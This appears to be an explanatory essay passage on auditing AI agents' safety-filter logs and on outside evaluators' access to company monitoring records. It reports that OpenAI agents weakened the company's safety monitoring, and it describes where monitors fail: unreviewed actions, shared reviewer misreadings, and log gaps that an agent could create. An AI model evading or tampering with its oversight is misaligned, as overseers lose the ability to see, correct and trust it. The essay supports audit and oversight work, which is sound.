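A filter's log may leave out most of what an agent did. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer checked 720 of 10,000 actions. At that rate, it would check 72,000 of the million in the example and deny 700, and an auditor who sampled only its approvals would learn nothing about the other 928,000. Anthropic's classifier similarly skips file edits inside the project folder and tools that can't change anything. Most unreviewed actions are probably harmless, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act without review inside the sandbox.

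With a two-stage filter, the auditor can get more from the same number of reviews. On Anthropic's 52 real cases, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full system 17%, so the first stage had flagged about 60% of the eventual misses before the second stage let them through. Suppose the guardrail in the example works the same way, and its first stage flags 85,000 actions, of which the second blocks 2,000:

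| Allowed actions | Total | Expected misses | Expected in a sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, then released | 83,000 | 1,200 | about 14 |
| Never flagged | 915,000 | 800 | about 1 |

The auditor should sample both groups separately and weight the results by group size. The 60% comes from only a handful of cases, so it can guide the choice of samples but can't replace them. The released actions are also easier to explain, because the second stage wrote out its reasoning before allowing them. If the company keeps those texts, an overseer can search them for repeated mistakes about consent, as Anthropic did.

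If blocks double from one month to the next, the agent may have become more dangerous, the company may have made the filter stricter, or people may have used the agent more. An overseer can separate the first two explanations by running last month's actions through the new filter. A low count can also reflect a well-behaved agent. In a test by the company Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with the filter on. But with the filter off, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the result provides little evidence of how much protection the filter added.

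### Who gets to read the records

Outsiders could not do most of this work until recently because companies kept the records to themselves. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, received private information from developers about how they used and monitored AI internally. The developers decided which of that information METR could publish.

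In October 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which will publish its own risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company says it can't publish all the evidence itself because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

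A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's monitors may have missed. It can read the monitoring records and sample the model's attempts at tasks. METR can therefore in principle search the items that nothing flagged, as the auditor in the example did, although these are training records rather than records of blocks in a product.

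Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, with limits on what they can access. Apollo Research will assess four claims, including that models have not attempted to subvert oversight during internal use. For the first stage, OpenAI promises access to monitoring systems and "flagged behaviors". Flagged behaviour can disprove the claim, but an absence of flags supports it only as far as the monitors are known to catch such attempts. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that risk depends partly on whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments.

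Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. They can ask for more material, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI's chief executive had promised employee-level access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that.

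EU law offers a narrower route. From January 2027, ChatGPT's search function will be subject to independent audits under the DSA. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that vetted researchers will also be able to request data to study systemic risks and judge whether OpenAI's measures against them are adequate. This data might include records of what a search filter blocked. Other researchers are entitled only to publicly accessible data, which excludes private logs. The designation also does not clearly cover a coding agent like Codex.

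### Threats to the record

Redaction can remove the detail that a verdict depends on. If a company hides the name of the database in the command "delete all rows from customers-production", readers can't tell whether the agent was about to destroy live data or a test copy. Replacing the name with a label such as "[production database]" would protect it and keep the evidence. Assessors working inside the company can also check the full text and publish only counts, such as "2 of 1,000", which reveal nothing about any user. They should draw the samples themselves, because a company that chose which actions they checked could leave out the worst.

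Some limits on publication are harder to work around. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee mentioned that a monitor had been off for two days, Apollo might be able to publish that over OpenAI's objection only if it had a complete log. Mowshowitz also quotes a safeguard that lets Apollo say when OpenAI declines to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

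Privacy affects which records exist. When Anthropic compared harm in sessions with and without its filter, it used only accounts that had agreed to let their data be used for training and analysis. Companies with confidential code may be less likely to agree, and their agents may do different work. OpenAI says Codex saves the reviewer's transcripts in the user's home folder by default. An auditor who relied on those copies would need the user's cooperation, and the user could delete the copies first.

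A rationale can faithfully report the reviewer's reasoning and still be wrong. Both companies use one of their own models to judge another, and two models with similar training may misread a request in the same way. The agent could then overstep its instructions, and the reviewer's rationale could wrongly explain why it had not. Removing the agent's messages, as Anthropic does, keeps the agent from persuading the reviewer but doesn't correct a misreading they share. An auditor can test for this by having people and another company's model judge the same sample before anyone reads the original rationales.

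An agent with enough access could interfere with the record. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. A gap in a log is easy to mistake for good behaviour, because no blocks are recorded while monitoring is off. Companies can keep logs on a system that the agent can't write to and number every entry, so that a deletion leaves a missing number. An auditor can then compare the number of actions in the filter's log with the number that the operating system or the network recorded independently. If the filter's log has 950,000 actions and the other records show a million, the auditor should investigate the missing 50,000 first.
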